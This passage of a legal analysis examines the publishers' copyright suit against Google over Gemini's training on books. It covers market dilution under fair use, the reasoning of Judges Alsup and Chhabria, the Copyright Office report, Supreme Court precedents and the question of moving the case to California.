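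The plaintiffs say they don't yet know where Google stored its copies or whether it used them for other products. If they discover that Google kept books it never trained on, their case will look much more like *Bartz*. The proposed class already includes the owners of such books.

### What Google could say about its copies

Publishers and authors sent many of these files to Google themselves. Alsup contrasted Anthropic's pirated library with Google Books, where the participants started from authorised copies and protected them with technical measures and legal agreements. He also let Anthropic scan the print books it had bought and train on the scans. Google can argue that copying a lawfully held ebook into a training set is no different.

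But Anthropic owned its print books outright, while the publishers say they supplied files to Google only for search or sale. Anthropic also destroyed each print book after scanning it, whereas Google would have kept the original file and made another copy.

Much may depend on what the agreements allow. The plaintiffs quote an internal Google document that lists "Restrictive licenses for certain partner Books content" as a problem, and the word "certain" suggests the terms varied. If an agreement was broad enough to allow AI development, Google would have a complete defense for the books it covered. Google would have to rely on fair use for books it scanned from libraries without the publishers' permission.

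Another internal document warns of "$10Bs-$100Bs in potential fines". The warning could help the publishers prove wilful infringement, but it doesn't show that the copying was illegal, since employees can worry about a lawsuit over lawful conduct.

Google has a different defense for its web scrapes, because it downloaded Common Crawl and not Z-Library itself. Alsup distinguished Anthropic's conduct from *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), in which Google's image search, while indexing the whole web, had copied pictures that other websites had pirated. For Anthropic, he wrote, "piracy was the point". Google can argue that any pirated books in C4, the dataset it made from Common Crawl, were incidental too. The publishers can reply that Google filtered out menus, offensive language and terms-of-use notices, but left in text from Z-Library and at least 27 other sites that the US government identifies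 as markets for piracy and counterfeits.

The publishers also have to show that C4 contains their books. They allege that it does, pointing out that Z-Library holds every Sample Work and that C4 includes books from one of Z-Library's web addresses, but they don't quote any text of a Sample Work from C4. The books may not be in it. About two-thirds of the training data for the first two versions of Llama came from Common Crawl, and neither side in *Kadrey* disputed that this portion contained none of the works at issue.

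### Evidence still missing

The plaintiffs give no sales figures for any Sample Work, before or after Gemini's release. They do say that Turow has sold more than 40 million books, which suggests how much he could lose but not whether he has lost anything.

The publishers also don't show that the flood of AI-written books comes from Gemini. Two of their best examples, the author of 171 books and the writer who left a prompt in a published text, also appear in their complaint against Meta as examples of competition from Llama. They also cite a 2026 study of hundreds of titles in Amazon's "Success" self-help category, which found that about three-quarters were probably AI-written. But they don't name the model behind those titles, and none of the Sample Works is a self-help book.

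This gap may not defeat the publishers' argument on fair use. Because the fourth factor covers widespread conduct, a judge could consider the combined effect of every developer that trains on books without permission. Chhabria also asked whether Llama could write competing books, not whether it had written the ones on Amazon. If the publishers sought actual damages, though, they would need to show losses that Google itself caused.

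The publishers have better evidence that copyrighted books improve Gemini. Besides Google's internal documents, they cite research in which readers preferred text from models trained on copyrighted books. Google may find this hard to dispute, because it will probably justify copying whole books under the third factor by saying that complete books make Gemini better. When Meta made that argument, Chhabria noted that it hurt the company on the fourth factor, because a better model can write better competing works.

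None of this shows how much the plaintiffs' own books contributed. For N. K. Jemisin's *The Fifth Season*, the plaintiffs quote Gemini output stating that its training data included the novel's text. That is weak evidence even of copying, since a language model can generate such a statement whether or not it's true.

### Four kinds of work

Chhabria's guesses about which books AI competition would hurt have different consequences for each kind of work in the complaint.

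Turow is too well known to have a strong dilution claim by Chhabria's reasoning. He should rely on direct substitution, and Gemini's summary of *Innocent* and its sequel to *Presumed Innocent* are good examples of that. Chhabria was more worried about new and lesser-known authors. Hachette presumably publishes many of them, but the novelists it chose for the Sample Works are Turow, Jemisin, Peter Brown and Lemony Snicket, who are all well known. A debut crime novel with disappointing sales would have been a better test of dilution.

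Lomax's Glacier guide is the Sample Work most like the gardening books that Chhabria thought AI could displace. A visitor who wants to know which trails are open may not care who wrote the answer. But the more a guide is valued for its facts, the more easily Google can argue that Gemini could have learned them from park websites. Because models benefit from authors' creative expression, Chhabria refused to treat AI competition as legitimate. Google could respond that Gemini needed very little of Lomax's expression to write a competing guide.

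As the plaintiffs explain, instructors usually choose the textbook for a course, and students then buy it along with some of the study aids. An AI-written economics textbook is therefore unlikely to take sales from Mankiw's unless instructors assign it. Students are freer to replace the study aids, and the plaintiffs say that Google is developing a "Homework Help" feature that answers questions from photographs. To support its acquisition claims, Cengage can also quote Anthropic's own lawyer, who told Alsup that letting anyone with a research purpose take any textbook "would destroy the academic publishing market".

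One of Elsevier's examples is a 2010 journal article about how a plant compound affects mouse cartilage cells. It's hard to imagine a Gemini article taking sales from it, because universities and hospitals often subscribe to large bundles of journals, and a scientist who needs this experiment can't use a different one. Someone who only wants the conclusion might accept a summary, much as Chhabria thought news readers would, but copyright doesn't protect the conclusion. Elsevier's best theory of harm is probably lost licence fees, if a New York judge follows *Texaco*.

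### Proving harm for a whole class

These differences are a problem for a class action. To recover damages for a class under the federal rule they cite, the plaintiffs must show that common questions predominate over individual ones. In paragraph 142 they list five common questions: whether Google copied the works, whether the copying infringed, what damages are due, whether Google acted wilfully, and whether it removed copyright information. They mention neither market effect nor fair use, though fair use presumably falls under the question of infringement.

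If the fourth factor depends on the book, some class members could defeat fair use while others couldn't. Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that different works may have different markets, and that plaintiffs whose works are unlikely to face meaningful AI competition may lose on fair use. Google could cite his opinion to argue that the judge in its case would have to consider millions of books and articles separately.

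The publishers' best reply is that they can prove harm to a whole market with the same evidence for every class member. An economist could compare sales in genres with many AI-written books to sales in genres with few. Everyone in the class is complaining about the same models, so they also share the questions of how copyrighted books affected Gemini's abilities, what the training was for, and how commercial it was. Each copyright owner could then choose statutory damages without proving an individual loss.

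That reply is persuasive for a group of similar books but less so for the entire class. Suppose half the class's books are romances whose sales fall by 12% because of AI competition, and the other half are memoirs that lose nothing. The economist can truthfully report an average loss of 6%, but that figure doesn't show harm to any memoir. The Copyright Act refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", not for books in general. A judge could create subclasses for romances, textbooks and other categories, but each would need to be narrow enough for its members to face similar competition.

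The acquisition counts largely avoid this problem. Alsup thought each pirated file displaced demand for a copy of the book, whatever its genre, and the settlement class in *Bartz* covered pirated books. Google's agreements with publishers could still raise individual questions if their terms differ.

### Predictions under each judge's reasoning

The predictions below are analysis, since neither judge has ruled on the complaint against Google. Both would want evidence the publishers haven't yet had a chance to gather.

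| Issue | Under Alsup's reasoning | Under Chhabria's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Close copies and retellings | Could change the result if ordinary users receive them | Could defeat fair use if Gemini readily produces infringing text or large parts of books |
| Dilution, including style mimicry | Google wins, even if the flood is real | Survives a motion to dismiss, then depends on sales evidence |
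| Lost licence fees | Google wins | Google wins if training is transformative |
| Copies from Google's own book services | Uncertain; depends on the agreements and on what Google kept | Probably the same result as for training |
| Copies from web scrapes | Publishers have a fair chance if Google kept pirated books it didn't train on | Probably the same result as for training |

Under Alsup's reasoning, the publishers would probably lose on training unless they showed that infringing text regularly reaches Gemini's users, but they could still win substantial damages on acquisition. They have a better chance on training under Chhabria's approach, but the acquisition counts would then succeed or fail with the training claim. If they reached summary judgment with only the facts in their complaint, Chhabria would probably reject the dilution argument again for lack of sales evidence. Their examples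 of close copying might be enough to get a trial on direct substitution, at least for Brown and Turow.

Chhabria may soon consider a very similar complaint, the publishers' lawsuit against Meta, which moved from New York to California in September 2026. PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned* (2026) reports that the publishers then asked for him as the judge and said that Meta agreed. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026), he ruled on 22 October that the suit was related to *Kadrey*. The publishers evidently think they can meet the standard he set in 2025, while Meta may expect him to find the evidence insufficient again.

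An appeal could change that standard. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair use ruling, arguing that judges have already reached different answers. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Alsup that competition from non-infringing works doesn't count as market harm, the dilution claim against Meta would fail even with excellent sales data, as would the one against Google if that case moves to California.

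## Should competition from non-infringing works count as harm?

Better sales data would help the publishers only if the law counts sales lost to works that don't infringe. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether it does, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. It is now before Judge Stein in New York, in the authors' and newspapers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein approved 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case. According to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side. At least 44 discuss market dilution.

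### The argument for counting it

The statute requires courts to consider how the use affects the "potential market for or value of" the work. The use here is Google's copying. If copying Becky Lomax's Glacier guide helps Gemini write guides that people read instead of hers, the lost sales are an effect of that copying. The statute doesn't require that the competing guides themselves infringe.

Supporters also appeal to the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a reason to write. The Authors Guild (2025), a writers' association that is suing OpenAI, welcomed Chhabria's view that a flood of AI-generated works would weaken that incentive. Suppose a park guide costs $40,000 to research and write, and the publisher expects to sell 6,000 copies at a margin of $9 each, or $54,000. If AI-written guides take a third of those sales, that falls to $36,000, which is less than the guide costs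 to produce. A publisher who expects this won't commission the guide, whether or not the rival guides would copy any of its sentences.

But the guide would also go unwritten if the rivals were human, or if somebody had trained the model only on park websites. The incentive argument explains why dilution might be bad for readers as well as writers, but not why copyright should be the remedy.

To count competition from non-infringing works as harm, supporters need to claim that those works exist only because of the disputed copying. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg (a leading copyright scholar) and Dhillon (2025) suggest in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* that fair use might not excuse copying that leaves no trace in the final text, if its effect is to replace the works copied. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during training, contrasts generative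 AI with Google Books. That search engine sent readers towards the books Google had copied, whereas developers copy books for generative AI to produce substitutes.

Kang reports that the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. A company that takes its raw material without paying has an advantage over rivals who pay for theirs. This is a reasonable answer to defenders of AI training, who often say that authors want protection from competition.

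### The Copyright Office's report

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on training generative AI, provides the most official support for market dilution. The Office advises Congress on copyright, and judges may consider its advice but don't have to follow it. When it asked for public comments in 2023, the Association of American Publishers argued that training a model to write competing works reduces the value of the works copied. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, wanted courts to consider harm to a creator's whole body of work. Meta, Anthropic, Authors Alliance and Google disagreed, arguing that general competition from works of the same type isn't the kind of harm the fourth factor covers.

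The Office mostly agreed with the copyright owners. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but thought the word "effect" was broad enough to cover dilution, and that the speed and scale of AI writing made the danger serious. It wrote that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used in training. It also expected readers to have more trouble finding an author's work.

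It described a further kind of dilution in music, where streaming services divide a pool of royalties among the works people play. Its example is a man whom prosecutors accused of collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The example shows how extra works can reduce other works' share of the pool, but it doesn't show that listeners preferred the AI songs, because the plays were allegedly fraudulent.

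The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that copyright doesn't protect style as a separate element, though an imitation may sometimes also copy protected expression. But it wrote that stylistic imitation "made possible by its use in training may impact the creator's market", even if the output isn't substantially similar to any particular work. It quoted the Writers Guild of America, whose members would have to compete with scripts from models trained on their own work. This is the best official support for the publishers' argument about Lomax.

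The support is thin, however. The discussion of dilution takes up about two pages and relies mainly on commenters' predictions. It is also hard to reconcile with a footnote a few pages earlier, where the Office says that harm must arise from an interest that copyright protects. In the footnote's example, taken from the Google Books ruling, a reader who needs one historical fact may find it in a snippet and not buy the book, but that lost sale doesn't count because nobody owns the fact. Nobody owns a style either, so by the same reasoning sales lost to imitation seem not to count. One possible answer, which the Office doesn't give in its discussion of style, is that the reader used only a fact, while Gemini's ability to sound like Lomax came from her actual sentences.

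Other parts of the report help Google more. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the Office's view that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative". But on licence fees, the Office sided with copyright owners more than either California judge did six weeks later. It thought the fourth factor should count against unlicensed training wherever a licensing market can meet developers' needs.

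The report is still officially a draft. The Copyright Office released a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, promising a final version "in the near future" and expecting no substantive changes. In August 2026 the Office still listed only the pre-publication version on its *Artificial Intelligence Study* page and said the final one would come "in the future". The Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress the day before the release, and it reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the day after. Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now* reports that the Supreme Court has refused to let the administration remove Perlmutter while her lawsuit over the firing continues. The draft therefore still represents the view of the person running the Office, but a successor could revise it.

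### Does copyright protect authors from lawful rivals?

Opponents of dilution start from the rule that copyright restricts copying but not competition. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who favour broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition" in its brief in the OpenAI case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of readers who buy non-infringing, AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*. Kang reports that the group says the author, Julia Quinn, has no right under copyright law to keep those books off the market.

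The law professor Edward Lee has published the most detailed attacks on the theory. *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny* (2025) traces the idea to trademark law, where dilution claims give extra protection to famous marks. Lee objects that the copyright version would penalise new works for belonging to the same genre as old ones. In *Why copyright dilution, endorsed by the Copyright Office’s Report* (2025), published on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he also argues that the theory is unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in their own writings, and he thinks that penalising non-infringing works goes beyond that power.

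The publishers can reply that they are challenging the copying, not the later competition. They have no claim against a seaside mystery written by hand, or with a model trained on licensed books, even if it outsells everything on Hachette's list. The copyright blog Copyhype calls the objection about non-infringing rivals a logical fallacy, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's example seems to miss this point. Quinn can object when a company copies her Regency romances to build a model that writes them, even though she can't stop other people from publishing their own.

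If a baker stole a rival's van and used it to sell bread, the rival would count the lost customers as part of the harm from the theft, even though anyone may sell bread. This comparison is weak because everyone already knows the theft was wrong, whereas the court in a fair use case considers harm partly to decide whether the copying was wrong. The publishers therefore can't assume that it was, though they start with some advantage because Google has to prove fair use.

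Lee's objection is harder to dismiss when a court considers remedies. The publishers want a permanent injunction. If sales lost to lawful books persuaded a judge to block a model, nobody could use that model to write lawful books. Awarding money instead would reduce this problem, though developers would presumably pass some of the cost on to users. Lee's constitutional argument seems weaker than his argument about genre. A judge who rejects fair use enforces the author's right against copying, which Congress clearly has the power to grant, and the new works remain legal.

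### What the Supreme Court has said

The Supreme Court's four main cases on fair use and markets give each side something to quote.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court said that a parody so cutting that it "kills demand for the original" does no harm that copyright recognises. Courts must distinguish criticism that only suppresses demand from infringement that "usurps" it. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) relies on this passage to argue that a use can be fair even if it destroys the market for a work.

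The passage shows that "effect" in the statute can't mean every effect, which weakens the simplest argument from the text. But a parody harms the song by making people like it less, while an AI-written romance takes the place of another romance that a reader would have bought. That looks more like usurping demand, but the Court used "usurps" to describe infringement, and the AI romance doesn't infringe. Dilution therefore doesn't fit clearly into either of the Court's categories.

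*Campbell* also contains the rule about widespread conduct. This helps the publishers, because one developer's copying might do little damage even if the whole industry's copying did a lot.

**Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985).** *The Nation* magazine had obtained Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed an article quoting about 300 words. *Time*, which had agreed to publish an excerpt, cancelled and refused to pay the $12,500 it still owed. The Court rejected fair use and called the fourth factor "undoubtedly the single most important element". (In *Campbell* it added that the factor's importance varies with the amount of harm and the strength of the other factors.)

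Some of the damage may have come from facts that *The Nation* revealed, which Ford didn't own. The Court said that once a copyright owner shows a reasonable probability that the infringement caused a loss, the burden shifts to the infringer to show that the loss would have happened even if it had taken no protected expression.

Opponents of dilution can point out that the Court cared about expression, but supporters can respond that the test is about cause and that uncertainty about the cause counts against the copier. If this test were applied to Moon guides, Hachette would first have to show that the training probably reduced its sales. Google would then have to prove that Gemini could have taken the same sales even if it had learned only from park websites. This case is probably the most useful of the four for the publishers, although it doesn't directly address competing works that contain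 no copied text.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court found that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of the Java programming platform. Google had copied them so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing apps for Android phones. The Court said judges should consider the source of lost sales as well as their size. It said they should also weigh the public benefits of the copying, partly by asking whether those benefits are "related to copyright's concern for the creative production of new expression".

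Google can argue that Gemini also helps people produce new expression. The publishers can answer that the copied Java code, unlike a novel, was largely functional and therefore far from the centre of copyright. The Court also accepted that Android was not a market substitute for Java, whereas the publishers allege that books generated by Gemini compete directly with theirs. In 2021 the Court had no reason to consider whether a million machine-written mysteries are the kind of new expression that copyright is meant to encourage.

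The Court also warned against circular reasoning about lost licence fees. Mass Law Blog argues that Chhabria's dilution theory revives this problem, since a copyright owner could define a market for AI training licences and then complain of losing it. That criticism is fair for claims of lost fees but not for dilution. When a reader buys an AI-written mystery instead of a human-written one, the human author loses a sale whether or not the law recognises a right to licence fees.

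**Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023).** The Andy Warhol Foundation licensed a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine for $10,000. The Supreme Court considered only the first fair use factor and ruled for Goldsmith because the portrait and the photograph served the same purpose of illustrating a magazine story about Prince. In a footnote, it described the fourth factor as concerned with "actual or potential market substitution". The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its OpenAI brief that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use decisions that AI developers rely on.

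*Warhol* helps the publishers show that one work can replace another without looking like an exact copy. A picture editor who needed a portrait of Prince could have used either Goldsmith's photograph or Andy Warhol's portrait. But Warhol had based his portrait on the photograph, which was still visible in it. Goldsmith did not object to portraits of Prince that didn't use her photograph.

In all four cases, the defendant's product contained some of what the defendant had copied. The rap song had part of Roy Orbison's lyrics, the article had Ford's words, Android had the Java commands and the portrait had Goldsmith's image. The Court has never ruled on a case in which none of the copied material appeared in what the public saw. When the Court says that substitution matters, it might mean only substitution by a product that contains the original's expression, or it might mean any substitution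 that resulted from copying that expression. The first reading fits the facts of these cases better, but the causal test in *Harper & Row* leaves the second possible.

### Protection for style by another route

A more specific objection concerns style. Section 102(b) lets everyone use ideas and methods, and courts treat style similarly. If Lomax can't stop an imitation of her style, it seems strange that sales lost to it could decide her publisher's case against Google. The fourth factor would give her some of the control that she lacks under the rest of the statute.

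The publishers again answer that they are suing over copied sentences. Any human writer may imitate Lomax, and so may a model trained without her books. A writer who owned an exclusive right in a style could stop both.

That answer is correct, but Google had also copied protected sentences in the Google Books case, and the Second Circuit still did not count sales lost because a snippet supplied a fact. A judge would need a reason to count sales lost to imitations of style but not sales lost to facts.

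The best reason is probably that the two have different sources. Suppose a Gemini guide takes 100 sales from Moon, 60 because its trail information is accurate and 40 because it sounds like Lomax. Gemini could have found the trail information on official websites, but it would have had much more trouble learning her voice without processing much of her prose. So although copyright protects neither facts nor style, the 40 sales may depend on copying her protected sentences in a way that the 60 don't. A strict opponent would still say that the 40 buyers received nothing Lomax owned, and under the first meaning of substitution that is enough to decide the question.

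Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, supports neither party in the OpenAI case in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), though he regards training as highly transformative. He calls individual rights "a poor fit" for the speculative, collective harms that people describe as dilution. But he says "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances.

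This seems to allow for cases in which a rival work is closely connected to a particular author's expression. A convincing imitation of a named author might qualify. The 39-cent seaside mystery almost certainly wouldn't, because it depends on thousands of books, none of which contributed much. Under *Campbell*, courts consider the effect of widespread copying, which partly answers this problem by letting them add up many small contributions. But each author would still be claiming harm from the use of everyone else's books.

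### Would the rule spread beyond AI?

Authors Alliance warns in its brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it", as Kang reports. Suppose a company copies 10,000 thrillers to build software that tells human writers where their plots drag. The software writes nothing itself, but it helps its users finish better thrillers, which take sales from the copied books. Under the logic of dilution, those lost sales would count against the company. Chhabria's emphasis on how many works one person can generate would probably protect such a tool, though he set no threshold.

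Authors Alliance has also objected that public libraries would fail a test based only on whether a use diminishes a market. This objection is less persuasive because libraries mostly lend copies they bought, which a separate rule allows without any need for fair use. The group also doubts that licence fees would support most writers, and expects large content owners to benefit and future authors to get nothing. The Authors Guild replies that writers earn their living by licensing their rights, and Meta's failed negotiations suggest that many authors hold the AI training rights to their books. In any case, who would receive the money is a separate question from whether the copying did any damage.

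This harm would be difficult to prove, and proving it might intrude on users' privacy. Mass Law Blog expects opposing experts to argue over how similar and how numerous the AI outputs must be, and over what period. Courts already hear evidence of this kind when they define markets in antitrust cases, so the difficulty is a reason to be cautious about counting this harm more than a reason to refuse to count it. Authors Alliance is more worried about privacy. It points to an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which record people's private drafts and questions. A chat log may show that someone asked for a mystery story, but it rarely shows whether they sold it or read it instead of buying a book.

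### A writer who reads every Moon guide

Suppose a writer borrows all of Hachette's Moon travel guides from the library, reads them, and writes a guide to Watkins Glen in the same friendly insider's voice. Her guide takes 500 sales from Hachette. Hachette has no claim against her, because reading isn't copying and she used none of its sentences, so she doesn't need a fair use defense.

AI developers find this example helpful, as Alsup did when he compared Claude to a person who emulates the modern classics. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) calls his comparison "fundamentally wrong" because "humans read; AI systems copy". The Authors Guild also rejects the comparison. According to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), the Copyright Office thought AI training differs from human learning in precision, speed and scale.

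It isn't obvious why the difference in copying should matter for the 500 sales. Suppose the writer photocopies the library's guides first so that she can mark them up at home. Hachette can then sue over the photocopies, and she may plead fair use. It would still be odd to hold the 500 sales against her, because she would have written the same book and taken the same sales if she had used the library's own copies. The photocopying cost Hachette at most the price of the guides she might otherwise have bought.

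Google doesn't have the same alternative. A computer can't train on a book without copying it, so if Hachette refuses a licence and fair use doesn't apply, Gemini has no lawful way to learn from Lomax's sentences. Any sales Gemini takes because of those sentences therefore result from the copying, unlike sales taken by the writer with the photocopies. This is a better answer to Alsup than speed or scale. But it relies on a technical fact about computers, and it won't convince someone who thinks that copies nobody reads should hardly matter.

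Competition on a large scale counts as harm only if the copying caused it. If a rival publisher hired 1,000 writers, sent them to the library and published 1,000 lawful travel guides, Hachette might lose half its sales and would still have no claim. Scale matters in Google's case because it makes the effect of the copying large enough to worry about.

The most defensible version of dilution would therefore keep Chhabria's comparison with models trained without copyrighted books, and count only the extra sales lost because a model was trained on them. The publishers would have to prove more under this version than under the Copyright Office's romance example, which counted every sale lost to AI novels. The Watkins Glen guide may not have needed Lomax's prose at all, so the lost sales counted for it might be close to zero.

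## Which court will decide, and what have courts said since 2025?

Judge Loretta Preska in New York has not yet decided whether to keep the publishers' case or send it to California. Her choice will probably determine which appeals court's rulings bind the trial judge. No appeals court has directly decided whether sales lost to non-infringing AI-written books count as market harm, but several have decided closely related cases.

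### Google's request to move the case

Federal law lets a judge transfer a case to another district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses and in the interest of justice. On 4 August Google wrote to Preska that it planned to file a motion to transfer the case to the Northern District of California. Google relies mainly on the first-filed rule, a presumption that the later of two overlapping lawsuits should go to the court that has the earlier one. The earlier lawsuit here is *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the authors' and illustrators' case before Judge Eumi Lee.

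In its reply letter of 10 August, Google gives four main reasons for a transfer:

- The publishers and their authors already belong to the class proposed in California, where a named plaintiff, Steven Almond, is suing over some of the same works.
- When Hachette and Cengage tried to join that case, they told Lee that a substantial part of the events had happened in her district.
- The main witnesses and technical evidence are at Google's California headquarters, and Lee has supervised more than eighteen months of discovery.
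- Google has agreements with some of the plaintiffs that require them to bring disputes in California.

The letter also reports the publishers' answers. They said that some of their claims fall outside the California class, that New York is "the historic center of U.S. publishing", and that Google has employees there who work on generative AI or licensing. They pointed out that the Google Books case took place in New York and mentioned a licence that requires disputes to go there. They also warned against letting a single court decide a nationwide issue. Google replied that three of the five plaintiffs are based outside New York, that the publishers had not identified the licence, and that similar cases are pending across the country anyway.

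Google probably has the better argument. It's hard for Hachette and Cengage to call California inconvenient six months after they asked to litigate there. Google treats their statement that the convenience factors "favor this District or are neutral" as a concession. It isn't really one, but under the first-filed rule they need those factors to clearly favor New York. The agreements could matter even more, since the Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that judges should enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but the most exceptional cases. However, Google's reply doesn't say what the agreements cover, and a clause in a contract about selling ebooks might not apply to AI training.

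New York judges don't always agree to requests to move a case to California. Failla (2025), in *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, refused to send two news publishers' case against an AI search company there, although the company is based in San Francisco. But both of those publishers are based in New York, and they had not first tried to join a case in California.

PayAuthors reported that Preska heard argument on 8 October and reserved her decision. She had apparently not ruled by early December. Google's request concerned a motion it had not yet filed, so her next order might only set a schedule for full briefs.

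### The related cases in California

The publishers' lawsuit against Meta is already in California, where Judge Vince Chhabria has ruled that it is related to *Kadrey*. After it moved, the authors in another New York case agreed to move theirs there too, according to PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026). PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports that Chhabria took over three more authors' cases on 28 October. He has set the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027.

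If Preska transfers the Google case, it will probably go to Lee rather than Chhabria, because the California court normally assigns related cases to the judge with the earliest one. This may partly explain why the publishers oppose a transfer, since Lee, unlike Chhabria, has not endorsed dilution and has already criticised their decision to sue in New York. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies attorneys' fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion* (2026) quotes her as calling that decision a tactic that would "surely duplicate efforts and waste judicial and party resources".

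Lee's own case against Google is moving slowly. She dismissed all claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, in September 2025. The two sides have since argued over whether to certify a class, but she had not ruled by 19 October 2026. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) reports that seven textbook authors asked in September 2026 to join the case and lead a subclass of their own. The existing lead lawyers answered that these authors already belong to the proposed class of book owners. Google called the request "too little, too late" and will oppose it at a hearing on 6 January 2027.

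Google also said the textbook authors' points support its view that ownership, licensing and damages need separate proof for each work. Lee's decision on class certification could therefore affect the New York case even if Preska keeps it.

### Which circuit's law would apply

The transfer statute doesn't specify which appeals court's reading of federal law applies after a transfer. For state law, the Supreme Court held in *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964) that the new court must apply the law the original court would have applied, so that a defendant can't get more favorable law by moving the case. The Court has never extended that rule to disagreements between federal circuits about a federal statute such as the Copyright Act.

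Most appeals courts have declined to extend it themselves. They reason that there is only one federal law, which each court should interpret as well as it can while following the appeals court above it. The Ninth Circuit took this view in *Newton v. Thomason* (1994), saying that when a federal claim is transferred to a court in its territory, only Ninth Circuit precedent binds that court. Lee would therefore almost certainly follow the Ninth Circuit, and any appeal from her decision would go there.

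### What the Second Circuit has said about lost sales

*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned university libraries that let people search the text of millions of scanned books. Most users saw only the page numbers where a term appeared and how often it appeared. The Second Circuit held that the fourth factor concerns only harm that occurs because the new use substitutes for the original. It added that harm from a transformative use doesn't count, because such uses "by definition, do not serve as substitutes for the original work". If Preska found that training Gemini was transformative and took this sentence literally, the publishers would lose on market harm regardless of their sales data.

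The Second Circuit has since been less absolute. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case, Judge Pierre Leval wrote that transformative copying could still harm a book if it revealed enough of the text to create "a significantly competing substitute". In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the court rejected fair use for a service it considered somewhat transformative. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let subscribers search for and watch clips of up to ten minutes, which the judges thought deprived Fox of licensing revenue. A New York judge can therefore call training transformative and still weigh the Mankiw passage or the Turow sequel against Google. But in both *Google* and *TVEyes*, the harm would have come from showing people the owner's own words or footage.

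Leval also explained that a lost sale doesn't count as market harm if it was lost because a snippet supplied a fact. In his example, a student learns from three lines of a biography that Franklin Roosevelt caught polio in 1921, and no longer needs the book. The sale doesn't count because Google would have been free to take the date from the biography and answer the question itself. Leval also held that an occasional lost sale isn't enough, and that the effect on the market must be meaningful or significant.

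The same reasoning could exclude sales lost to an imitation of Becky Lomax's style. Preska could decide that the passage covers only facts, but she couldn't ignore it. New York is therefore not an obviously good place to make the argument about style.

New York is a better place for the publishers to argue direct substitution. In 2024 the Second Circuit upheld the Southern District of New York's 2023 decision in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* against the Internet Archive, which had scanned print books and lent out the digital copies without a licence. The Internet Archive offered expert evidence that the lending had not reduced sales, but the appeals judges found it unpersuasive. Chhabria, by contrast, accepted Meta's evidence that sales had held up. Google might therefore find it harder in New York to rebut the Turow and *Wild Robot* examples with a sales study alone.

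### What the Ninth Circuit has said

The Ninth Circuit's best-known precedents on competition favour Google. One is *Sega v. Accolade*, which Judge Alsup relied on in *Bartz*. *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix* (2000) is even closer to the publishers' argument. Connectix repeatedly copied the software inside Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, but the finished program contained none of Sony's code. The judges accepted that Sony would probably lose console sales, but held that copyright didn't give it a monopoly over machines that play its games.

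If the PlayStation were a Moon guide and the program were Gemini, this would look like a rejection of dilution. But Chhabria distinguished *Sega* because language models benefit from an author's expression, whereas Accolade copied code to learn how it functioned. Connectix copied code for the same purpose, so his distinction would apply to its case too. Lee could accept that distinction or, like Alsup, find it unnecessary.

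For close imitations, the most useful Ninth Circuit case is *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). ComicMix's *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!* put *Star Trek* characters into careful recreations of Dr. Seuss's illustrations. The trial judge ruled for ComicMix, partly because Dr. Seuss's company hadn't shown any likely harm to its sales. The appeals judges reversed, saying that ComicMix had to prove there was no harm, including to the market for authorised adaptations. That reasoning fits a robot story that repeats most of Peter Brown's plot well.

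The circuits differ more clearly on licence fees. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees for journal articles as market harm. That decision would bind a judge in New York but not one in California, so Elsevier has the most to lose from a transfer. For the novelists and travel writers, the judge may matter more than the circuit, since neither appeals court has ruled on a model that can produce competing books in very large numbers.

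### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

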